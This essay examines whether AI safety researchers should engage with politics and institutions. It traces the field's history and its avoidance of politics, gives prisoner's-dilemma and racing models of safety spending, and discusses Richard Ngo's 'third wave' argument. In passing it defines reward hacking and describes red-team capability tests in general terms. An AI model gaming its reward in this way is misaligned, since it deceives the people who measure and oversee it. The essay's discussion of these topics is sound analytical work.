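# Should AI safety engage with politics, power and institutions?

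## What AI safety is and what engaging with politics can mean

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from very capable future systems. The term also refers to the people who do this work. Many of them joined because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The field grew out of philosophy and mathematics, took up machine learning later, and for most of its history focused mainly on technical questions. Its members now disagree about how much attention politics deserves and whether they should take part in it.

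People disagree about what AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any project aimed at reducing harm from AI systems. This would include work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and the private concentration of power. They acknowledge that many researchers and organisations use a narrower definition, centred on catastrophic harm from future systems. The dispute over politics is mostly among people who use the narrower one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave some political questions outside even the broad definition. Safety researchers usually take for granted that an outcome is harmful and look for ways to prevent it. Questions about power and legitimacy (whether the people affected accept that someone has the right to decide) do not fit this approach. For example, a company could have no right to make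 certain decisions with an AI system even if the system harms nobody.

The central technical problem in AI safety is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, turned a philosophical worry into a list of engineering problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task the score is meant to measure, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose abilities exceed the supervisor's. In related work, interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations, evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves under attack, and governance researchers propose rules and institutions.

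AI ethics is a separate field, with its own community and institutions, concerned with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety specialists; the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. They sorted papers by keyword, so the exact numbers depend on the word lists, but the separation is clear. AI ethics made institutions and injustice central to its work, so a safety researcher who wanted to learn about them had to turn to a field where few colleagues had ties.

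### Who does the work, and where the field came from

AI safety researchers work at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and at nonprofits such as Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates the most advanced models. Others work at universities, for instance at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Governments have also set up institutes to test and monitor AI, of which Britain's is the best known. People move between these places. Christiano, for example, led a safety team at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

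Much of the nonprofit money comes from a few funders. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the largest is Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), which gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

The field drew its early staff and habits of thought from two overlapping movements, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first aimed to speed up the arrival of an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, but in 2005 the institute turned to the dangers of such an AI. The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's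 writings and the web forum LessWrong. Its members try to improve their own reasoning, and they value quantitative argument and openness to inconvenient truths. EA, which got its name in Oxford in 2011, uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its donors came to regard existential risk as a leading cause, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy alone had given $330 million to the field.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as a single "epistemic community" with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, through web forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and research papers. In such a community, a norm that takes hold on a couple of forums, as staying out of politics did, can quickly reach funders and company research teams.

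### Four activities that go by one name

People in AI safety who argue about "getting political" may mean any of four activities, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to another.

For example, a researcher who builds tests for dangerous capabilities picks a harm, such as instructions for making a toxic chemical, and writes down what an imagined attacker wants, knows and can do. Then she plays the attacker, tries to get the model to help, and records how much it helps.

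Analysing politics would mean asking what happens to her results. Perhaps a company whose model fails the test can release it anyway. Perhaps a defence ministry would see a high score as a reason to buy the model. These are factual claims, which she can investigate without favouring any party or candidate. Such work is sociopolitical thinking, the analysis of how power, institutions, ideologies and social conflict will shape AI, and how AI will shape them.

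She might then use that analysis to choose her technical work. If she concludes that companies will ignore any result that outsiders can't check, she can design a test that a government institute can run by itself. If she comes to worry more about a small group using AI to seize power than about a lone poisoner, she can test for the abilities such a group would need. In both cases she is still doing engineering and hasn't asked officials for anything.

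She goes further if she advocates policies, for example by drafting a law that would require companies to run such tests before release, or by briefing legislators on one. Much of this work is nonpartisan. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends proposals that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal governments already have. One of her examples in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* is improving governments' ability to monitor AI capabilities, which can appeal to officials who care about innovation or national security.

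Taking sides means giving money to a candidate, working on a campaign, or telling the public that one party is the problem. US law treats this differently from other kinds of engagement by barring tax-exempt charities from backing candidates. This is one reason so many nonprofits avoid taking sides.

Political engagement, meaning action intended to change public decisions, includes advocacy and campaigning but not analysis. A researcher also can't fully control whether people see her advocacy as taking sides. If one party adopts her testing bill and the other campaigns against it, many people will see her as partisan even though her proposal hasn't changed.

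### Why the field kept its distance

The slogan most often attached to the old habit of avoiding politics comes from Yudkowsky's February 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He argues that people evolved to treat arguments as soldiers, defending every one on their own side and attacking every one on the other, because being on the wrong side of a political argument could get our ancestors killed.

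Yudkowsky's advice is narrower than his diagnosis. He says that anyone making a point about science or rationality should avoid illustrating it with contemporary politics. His example is a stock puzzle from AI research about reasoning with conflicting rules: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky objects that the choice of Nixon distracts readers and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. For a point that is inherently political, he recommends a historical example such as Louis XVI. He says writers whose topic is a current dispute, such as attempts to ban evolution from school curricula, can discuss it but should not blame a whole party.

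"I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical," Yudkowsky writes, and he calls politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality. The essay doesn't discuss lobbying, elections or AI policy. But Yudkowsky also calls politics a terrible domain in which to discuss rationality unless everyone present is already rational, and a reader who believes that could sensibly conclude that a young community should avoid the subject.

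Many seem to have drawn that conclusion. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an August 2025 post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists the harms of not discussing politics: newcomers infer that politics does not matter, nobody publishes political analysis for others to build on, and members end up with a poor model of the US government. The writer suspects that the slogan helped to produce this silence, but notes that the essay itself does not argue against talking about politics. This is one member's impression, and nobody has measured the slogan's influence. The forum also had an explicit policy of limiting political discussion. Gertler's *Politics on the EA Forum*, written during a US presidential campaign, justified the policy on the grounds that partisan debate polarises public forums and consumes a community's attention.

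A preference for neglected problems had the same effect. Effective altruists commonly compare causes by their scale, how tractable they are and how few people already work on them. Party politics does badly on neglectedness because it already attracts vast sums of money and many professionals. A commenter under the 2025 post objected that it contained no argument that politics was neglected or tractable. Another replied that this was the wrong test, because the post was mainly a call for political context in research the community was already doing. The reply seems right. Crowding is a reason to doubt that one more campaign donation will change much, but it is no reason for a researcher to stay ignorant of who will control the systems she is testing. It is also a weak objection to advocacy on regulating advanced AI, which hardly anyone was doing for years.

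There was also a strategic fear that publicity could start the race it was supposed to prevent, because a government persuaded that advanced AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may decide to get it first. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected related reasons that people around her gave for not trying to slow AI down. One was that restraint would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, leaving the lead to others. Another was that campaigning for restraint would betray friends at AI companies whose goodwill the safety community needed. Grace thought many of these reasons were at least somewhat wrong. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic, though she said she knew only her own corner of the community.

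The fear had some basis. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's lead donor and soon became DeepMind's first investor. Worry about AI had already helped create a company that set out to build it. But this happened through private introductions, which counts against the view that quiet influence is safe and only publicity is dangerous.

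The field also never avoided politics altogether. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) documents open letters, statements of principle and government consultations from 2015 on, including contributions to more than 30 national and international AI strategies by AI researchers, some of whom came from AI safety. The safety community mostly avoided the mass public and political parties. When a long-time reader of LessWrong asked in 2023 *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, one organiser answered that the community's thinkers had little faith in the wider public conversation and sometimes discouraged outreach. Others defended the community's record, saying that it had been tiny, that voters cared far more about health care and the economy, and that any media plan would have gone stale within a couple of years. Those are fair points about public campaigning before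 2022, but they don't explain as well why so little political analysis was ready when the moment came.

### How things stand in December 2026

In the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, prominent researchers called publicly for a pause in AI development, the heads of the leading companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and, by Campos and Schiff's account, the AI safety movement shifted much of its effort to policy. Government support proved unreliable. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but the Paris summit in the same series, held in early 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit", and the US vice president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

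Since then AI has become an election issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on it in the US midterms of November 2026, as the law firm WilmerHale described that month in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, and groups that favour stronger safety rules spent money on the races. Members of Congress have made several proposals to regulate the most advanced systems, but none is law yet. Protesters against the AI race have rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Professional safety advocacy remains small. In *The Flood*, Leicht counts only a handful of safety advocacy organisations in Washington and warns that the new money entering AI politics will mobilise opponents if it is spent too narrowly and visibly.

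So the field is already involved in politics, whether or not its members wanted to be. Two separate questions remain. The first is whether people in AI safety should understand politics, by studying power and institutions as seriously as they study models. The second is whether they should act in it, by advocating policies or taking sides. The 2025 post calls for far more political analysis but says that most of the community should stay nonpartisan.

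## How the effect of a safety technique depends on institutions

The simplest reason for a safety researcher to study politics is that companies, governments or armies decide whether to use her techniques, which systems to use them on, and what to do with the time or money they save.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, including advances called "safety" or "alignment". An AI that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build an unsafe AI, for instance by writing the code. Tools for seeing inside a model help its developers understand it, so they can build the next one sooner. A truthful AI will give truthful answers to someone who asks how to build something dangerous.

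Critch also objects to sorting projects along a line from "safety" to "capabilities". He argues that companies quickly turn better alignment into better products, so safety work tends to bring powerful AI closer. But he doesn't think sooner is always worse. If computing power accumulates for years before anyone learns how to build a very capable system, that system could use all of it at once and improve abruptly. He offers no rule for telling good projects from bad ones, but says researchers have to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

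Critch's examples show that each technique could do harm, but not that it probably will. A researcher could accept all of them and still reasonably think obedient AI is a good bet, on the grounds that a person misusing a controllable system would usually do less damage than a system nobody controls. But this view depends on guesses about who will have such systems, how hard they will be competing and who could stop them. Those guesses are already a social model, which Critch is in effect advising her to check.

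Critch says little about why an organisation would neglect a good technique. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, had offered an economic explanation six months earlier in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023). He said that safety is expensive because keeping people in charge would make a company far slower. Colleagues at an AI company now take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, while an AI could decide in milliseconds. Safety is also a common good. When one company lowers the risk of human extinction, everyone benefits, including its rivals, so the company that bears the expense gets only a small share of the benefit.

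Krueger calls one consequence the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable well before anyone has good reason to trust it, which creates huge pressure to deploy it. He imagines a system that would make its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 deaths on average. But the owner's own chance of dying is one in a million, which plenty of people would accept for far less than a billion dollars.

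So partial progress on alignment can make things more dangerous for a while. Krueger thinks even complete success wouldn't be enough. It wouldn't settle who controls the aligned systems, and he doubts that today's laws and norms would cope with the change. If everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, he says, many people would exploit flaws that nobody is clever enough to exploit now.

### Two companies and one shared danger

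An example with invented numbers illustrates Krueger's point. Two companies build similar AI systems, and an accident at either would hurt both. Each can spend 10 on safety measures that reduce expected damage by 6 for itself and by 6 for its rival.

If both companies spend, each pays 10 and saves 12, a gain of 2. If only one spends, it loses 4 and the other gains 6. Each company is therefore better off not spending, whatever the other does. As a result, neither spends, and each gains nothing instead of 2.

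| Cost of safety | Both spend | One spends alone | Its rival, spending nothing | Neither spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 each | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 each | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and an institution can solve it. A law could require both companies to spend. A fine of 5 for not spending would also work, because each company would then do better by spending, whatever its rival does. It would lose 4 instead of 5 if the rival doesn't spend, and gain 2 instead of 1 if the rival does.

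Technical research can also solve this problem. Suppose researchers reduce the cost of the same protection to 5. A company then gains 1 by spending alone. If its rival spends, it gains 7 by also spending and 6 by not spending. Each company therefore spends even without a rule. In general, a company will pay for safety on its own when the cost is below what it saves itself, here 6, while both companies gain from spending together whenever the cost to each is below 12. Institutions are needed when the cost falls between 6 and 12, and research can make such cases rarer by making safety cheaper.

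Some technical researchers state this aim explicitly. A Google DeepMind research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most mental work.) One of its examples is an AI agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read. Such an agent may be slower than one that doesn't, and speeding it up would make it easier for a company to choose.

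The illustration is probably more favorable to technical work than reality is. With more companies, each gets a smaller share of the benefit. If the same 12 were spread over four companies, each would save itself 3, and none would spend voluntarily unless the cost fell below 3. The economist Li Gan gets a similar result from a formal model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and adding labs makes each more eager to race.

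Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt don't work for or own AI companies. Suppose safety measures cost each company 20, and each company's measures save the public 30 on top of what they save the two companies. If both companies spend the 20, each saves 12 and so loses 8 overall. They wouldn't agree to that even if they could make the agreement binding. The public would gain 60, but only someone acting for the public would have a reason to require the spending.

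This has a real counterpart. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading figures in American AI increasingly thought a slowdown might become necessary, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". That week, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of the top AI companies, including some senior executives, sought an institutional solution by asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever had to.

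In September they got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model the audits can lower risk by increasing safety effort, but each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

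### When companies spend the savings on speed

The hopeful half of the illustration, where cheaper safety removes the need for a rule, assumes that safety measures don't change what else the companies do. Suppose each company can also release its system early, which wins 7 in sales from its rival. Without safety measures, an early release would cause the company 8 in expected damage, so it isn't worth it. The measures reduce the expected damage to 6 for the company and 6 for its rival. Once safety costs only 5, each company buys it and then releases early, because the 7 in sales is more than the 6 in damage to itself.

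When both do this, the sales cancel out. Each company avoids 12 in damage thanks to the safety measures but suffers 12 in new damage from the early releases. Each is in as much danger as before the breakthrough and has paid 5 for the safety measures. A rule against early release would restore each company's gain of 7.

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) built a more general model of this choice, which readers can try in the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, the group that made the app with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems cheaply and tell every company how to do it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as ever. The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, this usually cancels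 only part of the safety benefit. Companies in a race have a stronger reason to take the extra risk, and in the model this can cancel the entire benefit.

Whether companies trade extra safety for performance depends on how careful they were to begin with. A reckless company already makes its systems as powerful as it can, so it can't turn extra safety into extra performance, and the safety gain lasts. A fairly careful company has been holding performance back, and it can raise performance when safety becomes easier to achieve. Oddly, this means small safety improvements help most reliably when companies care least about safety, while only large improvements are certain to help when companies are careful. In the model, a safety improvement can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice.

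The philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) presents an extreme version of this worry, in which safety measures might let an AI become more powerful before it fails, so that its failure does more harm. It compares AI to a rock climber who is bound to fall, and whose better equipment only lets him fall from higher up. The argument depends on failure being certain, which nobody has shown.

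Other economists have found that safety research can make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Faster safety research widens the range of conditions in which each firm is willing to hold back as long as the other does. But even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can, two firms that expect each other to race will still race when the danger is low enough.

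The two models disagree mainly because they treat safety differently. In Trager and colleagues' model, each company chooses how much safety to build into its product and can trade it for performance. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves on its own, for both firms at once, and that a firm pauses to let it catch up. Real safety research has features of both, since anyone can read a published technique but each company has to pay to apply it. Neither model can establish how often cheaper safety leads to more speed, but both imply that a researcher can't tell from the technique alone whether it will.

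Gan compares the two remedies more directly, though only for an imagined scenario. In it, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, reduces that chance to about 54%. If the labs all slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly, the transition takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

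Gan's assumptions favour slowing down. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate. Gan assumes that safety learning would continue at half its normal rate with no computing power devoted to it, so time alone adds a lot of learning. Gan also assumes that the 25% produces more ordinary safety research, with diminishing returns, so the comparison doesn't cover a breakthrough.

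The answer also depends on how much delay people will accept. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan lets a regulator delay a single lab by at most a year and limits how much service the lab's customers can lose. Under these limits, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows the lab lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. So if only a short delay is politically possible, extra safety research may achieve nearly all of the available reduction in risk. Technical researchers would therefore want to know how much delay people will accept.

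In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants played a simplified race to develop AI, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also tended to copy their rival's choice from the previous round. Volunteers in a game risk much less than a company does, so this is only weak support for the models.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the competing AI companies, has come to a similar view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood quotes, he grants that learning to steer models brings some commercial benefit. But he expects competition to make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of AI acting by itself, and writes, "I believe the only solution is legislation."

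### What belongs to the field

If the value of a safety technique depends on institutions, someone has to study them, and people disagree about whether that is AI safety's job. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the field's technical agenda was "inadequate" and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system as part of the social systems around it. After a workshop he helped organise, Stanford Ethics in Society reported that he hoped to combine technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

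"Only" seems too strong. When safety takes few enough resources and companies can't sacrifice it for speed, a purely technical advance is enough. But nobody can know whether those conditions hold without examining the companies, so Lazar and Nelson are right that a technical agenda alone can't set the field's priorities.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a different reason for wanting a broad field. They reject both the narrower definition centred on future catastrophes and another that makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, because, they argue, both separate problems that belong together. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such things. They also think a broad field would prevent more harm, because funders and officials would judge each project by how much harm it prevents and wouldn't dismiss any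 for its topic or method. They conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it prevented the most harm. This works in principle, but it assumes that people can compare, say, an audit for racial bias with a test of whether a model helps people make bioweapons. Funders find such comparisons very hard, whereas a narrow field at least has a question that its researchers can get good at answering.

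*Risk of What* raises a more practical objection. It argues that safety should cover psychological harm but not harms that arise from whole social systems, because these are too diffuse for the methods safety engineers use to identify, analyse and evaluate risks. That is a good reason not to rely on those methods for the problem of concentrated power, but it doesn't show that nobody in AI safety should study the problem by other means.

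Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, approached the dispute by counting papers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, finished on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from eleven influential papers and following citations. After reading titles and abstracts, and then whole papers, they kept 383.

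Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight groups by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group was about problems caused by noisy data and outliers, such as an image classifier failing when some of its training pictures are mislabelled. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour and included a few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety and that the public wrongly identifies it with extinction risk.

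The result is partly due to the method, since a search for "robust" will find a lot of work on robustness whether or not the researchers would say they work on AI safety. The review also leaves out most unpublished papers, as well as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk happens, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their counts are good evidence that many researchers work on making AI safe without worrying about extinction, but we can't infer much from them about the community that is now arguing over politics.

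Widening the list of harms a field covers wouldn't by itself lead anyone to study institutions, though the dispute tends to blur the two issues. Most of the 383 papers are on the broad side of the dispute by topic, but most are also plain engineering papers that test algorithms without discussing who will use them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves list the integration of social and political considerations as an open problem. Meanwhile, a researcher who cares only about extinction might spend her whole career studying treaties.

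Engaging with politics and institutions might put safety researchers in touch with people who already do. Krueger said in his talk that AI ethics researchers have a lot of the expertise needed to support governance, and that as far as he could tell, nobody in the safety community really understood that expertise. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers from the two fields, found that both were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But Roytburg and Miller found that collaboration between the fields depends on a handful of people, and that the fields would separate much further if even a few of those people left.

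### The case for technical specialisation

None of this shows that a particular technical researcher should change what she does. There are good arguments for leaving her alone.

One argument for leaving politics to others is comparative advantage. Someone who has spent years training and studying neural networks is unusually good at that, but probably no better than average at persuading a senator, and there are already lawyers, lobbyists and political scientists to do political work. This is a strong argument against turning researchers into campaigners, and it also counts against having each of them do their own political science. It doesn't count against the field employing political scientists, or against researchers reading their work. A bridge engineer has to look at a traffic survey before deciding how strong the bridge should be, even if someone else carries out the survey.

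The shortage of technical talent strengthens the same argument, because every hour that a rare specialist spends elsewhere is hard to replace. But a researcher who spends a week each year finding out who is likely to use her work, and how, gives up only about 2% of her time. A serious campaign can take all of her time and may go on for years. The shortage is therefore a much stronger reason to be careful about activism than about analysis.

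Political work also has weak feedback. If an experiment fails, a researcher often knows within days and can try again. A law may take years to have any effect, many other things will have changed by then, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. People can therefore spend a decade on a political strategy that does nothing, or does harm, without finding out.

Unlike the others, this argument is an objection to analysis almost as much as to activism. A theory about how governments will respond to AI can also go unchecked for years, and clever people with no experience of government may find a wrong one very convincing. This slow feedback is the best reason for technical researchers to distrust their own political ideas. But a researcher who refuses to think about institutions still has to guess how they will behave when she chooses a project, and leaving the guess unexamined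 won't improve it. Anyone can also quickly check some facts about institutions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release, or whether a government institute got access to the model in time. Slow feedback is a reason to begin with questions like these and to treat grand theories as tentative.

The world needs technical solutions whatever happens in politics. If a law required companies to show that their systems were safe and nobody knew how to show it, officials could only ban the systems or leave the law unenforced. Delay without research wouldn't help much either. In Gan's model of the race, slowing down reduces risk because people learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, they would only spend longer living with dangerous systems.

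This argument is decisive against abandoning technical work, but neither Critch nor Krueger proposes that. It is not a reason to avoid analysis, or for other people to avoid activism. It also doesn't settle which technical solutions to work on, and that choice depends partly on politics. If companies are likely to adopt safety measures mainly to satisfy a regulator, a modest technique that still works when they implement it half-heartedly may be more useful than a better one that depends on their goodwill.

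## Richard Ngo's case for sociopolitical thinking

Critch and Krueger ask what companies and governments will do with a safety technique. Richard Ngo, a philosopher and AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, asks a similar question about the whole field in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025). He argues that AI safety now has enough influence to do serious damage by accident, and that to avoid this, its members need to understand how societies change. The piece began as a talk at a 2024 conference for effective altruists, shortly before the US presidential election, and he published the transcript in March 2025. Many readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum accepted the general argument but attacked the claims he built on it.

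### Three waves

Ngo divides the history of AI safety and EA into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people were orienting themselves. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and blogs such as LessWrong developed big ideas about the future that few others were discussing. The second wave was mobilisation, when Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team started work and Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. In the third, the field began to affect the wider world. Ngo's examples include safety summits, open letters, the upheavals at OpenAI, and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor.

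Ngo thinks each wave needed a different ethical outlook. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, suited the first because it led people to look for important problems that everyone else was missing. People in the second wave were running organisations and moving money, and could easily be tempted to lie a little for the cause, so they needed deontology, a set of rules about what one may not do. Politics has few clear rules, and a politician can do a great deal of harm without breaking any of them, so Ngo recommends virtue ethics, which concentrates on character, for the third wave. He says other people will want to work with the field if its members do the right things for the right reasons.

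Ngo sees these outlooks as compatible. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that defenders of the main moral theories were climbing the same mountain from different sides. Ngo claims that even someone who cares only about consequences will get good ones on a political scale only by being virtuous. This is partly a factual claim about what works in politics, and he offers little evidence for it.

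His more practical point is that influence can do harm as well as good. A new company or charity can reasonably chase a rare, enormous success because it usually just closes if it fails, but someone who shapes AI regulation can make things enormously worse.

Suppose a campaign has a probability *p* of doing an amount of good *S*, and otherwise does the same amount of harm. Its expected value is *S*(2*p* − 1). If *S* is 100 and *p* is 0.55, the expected value is 10. Doubling *S* with a bigger campaign raises it to 20, but raising *p* to 0.65 instead, by understanding the situation better, raises it to 30. If *p* is only 0.45, the expected value is −10, and a bigger campaign makes it worse.

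But if campaigners already have good reason to be 95% sure they are helping, their campaign is worth 90. Doubling its size would add another 90, while becoming certain would add only 10. So Ngo's advice to worry more about direction than size depends on how often well-meaning people get the direction wrong.

Ngo's case also depends on the field having influence at scale. In a reply on LessWrong, Noosphere89 thought that the wider world hadn't weighed in on AI safety much yet and might never do so, especially if AI improved too fast for institutions to keep up. The 2026 US midterms, with candidates of both parties campaigning on AI, support Ngo's view on this.

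### The warning from environmentalism

Ngo's main example of a movement getting the direction wrong is environmentalism. He says environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that the environmental laws they won became the biggest obstacle to building clean energy in America. They also opposed geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to limit warming, and golden rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A. Ngo does credit them with channelling money into solar power. He tells his audience to take all this about 80% as strongly as he puts it.

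Ngo can imagine AI safety doing similar harm. Restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify, might slow research on how models work internally. Putting AI under central control might make a takeover easier. Badly designed rules might keep companies from using new safety techniques, and safety advocates might worsen relations between the United States and China. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

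Ngo's environmental history drew criticism even from people who shared his frustration. jackva, an EA Forum commenter who often criticises mainstream environmentalism, agreed that the movement had done more harm than people commonly realise but found Ngo's description too extreme to take seriously. Ngo blamed an "Environmental Protection Act" that doesn't exist; he meant the National Environmental Policy Act. jackva also said that environmentalists were not solely responsible for the decline of nuclear power and had done a huge amount of good by reducing air and water pollution.

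Others objected to the claim about climate change. Noosphere89 pointed out that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing it. philbert schmittendorf added that nuclear plants cost a lot to build and take a long time to pay for themselves, so they probably wouldn't have replaced fossil fuels quickly even without protests.

Ngo admitted the slip about the law and said it had been sloppy to write "caused" without qualification. He conceded that pressing the example so hard in a talk about AI was probably "a bit of an own goal". But he had been provocative on purpose. He said that people know about each of these failures but treat them as unfortunate accidents, and that together they demonstrate that the movement is deeply broken.

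He hasn't shown that. He would have to weigh the failures against cleaner air and cheaper solar power, and explain what the failures have in common. A warning to AI safety needs much less. If opposition to nuclear power or golden rice did great harm, then a popular and well-meaning movement can do great harm, even if environmentalism has been good for the world overall.

Readers also disagreed about the solution. Raemon replied on LessWrong that "be virtuous" is too vague to act on, because it matters a lot which virtues people have. Raemon thought environmentalists lacked particular virtues rather than virtue ethics in general. Noosphere89 thought environmentalists should have been more willing to calculate consequences, whereas Ngo suspects that trying to maximise expected value contributed to the disaster at FTX.

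Both could be right, since a campaigner who refuses to compare the dangers of nuclear and coal has a different fault from a financier who gambles with other people's money. Truth-seeking, a virtue Ngo names, would help with both faults. But even a very honest campaigner can't tell whether a law will help unless she knows how governments and companies will respond to it.

### Talent, bureaucracy and two fears about AI

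This is why Ngo wants sociopolitical thinking, which he describes as big-picture analysis that starts from first principles, draws on history where it can, and looks for deep forces that others haven't noticed. His examples are Francis Fukuyama on the end of history, Thomas Friedman on globalisation, and Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Ngo says that while everyone else argued about economics, Cummings was thinking about the social and cultural forces that shape nations over decades or centuries.

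Ngo says these thinkers may be right or wrong, which is an odd recommendation in a field where the main worry is supposed to be getting the direction wrong.

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he also suggests that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical alignment research, because he thinks agency follows the same principles at every scale.

In the second half of the talk, Ngo himself attempts the kind of analysis he wants. He warns that he is far outside his expertise and asks people to tell him where he is being an idiot. He proposes that two forces explain much of what is happening in the world.

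One of Ngo's points is that technology increases the returns to talent. Inventors once took a long time to affect people in other countries, whereas an engineer at Google can now make a change that reaches a billion people immediately. Ngo reads a chart as showing that the telephone took about 900 months to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT's time is almost too short to see on the same chart. He also shows data in which each extra IQ point adds about twice as much income in a recent generation as in an earlier one.

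The other is that bureaucracy keeps growing. Ngo cites government spending, public debt and the number of pages of regulation added each year. He notes that if the number of pages added each year rises steadily, the total grows with the square of time, assuming governments rarely repeal old rules. He thinks bureaucracies spread blame so thinly that nobody inside them is ever in a position to take a stand.

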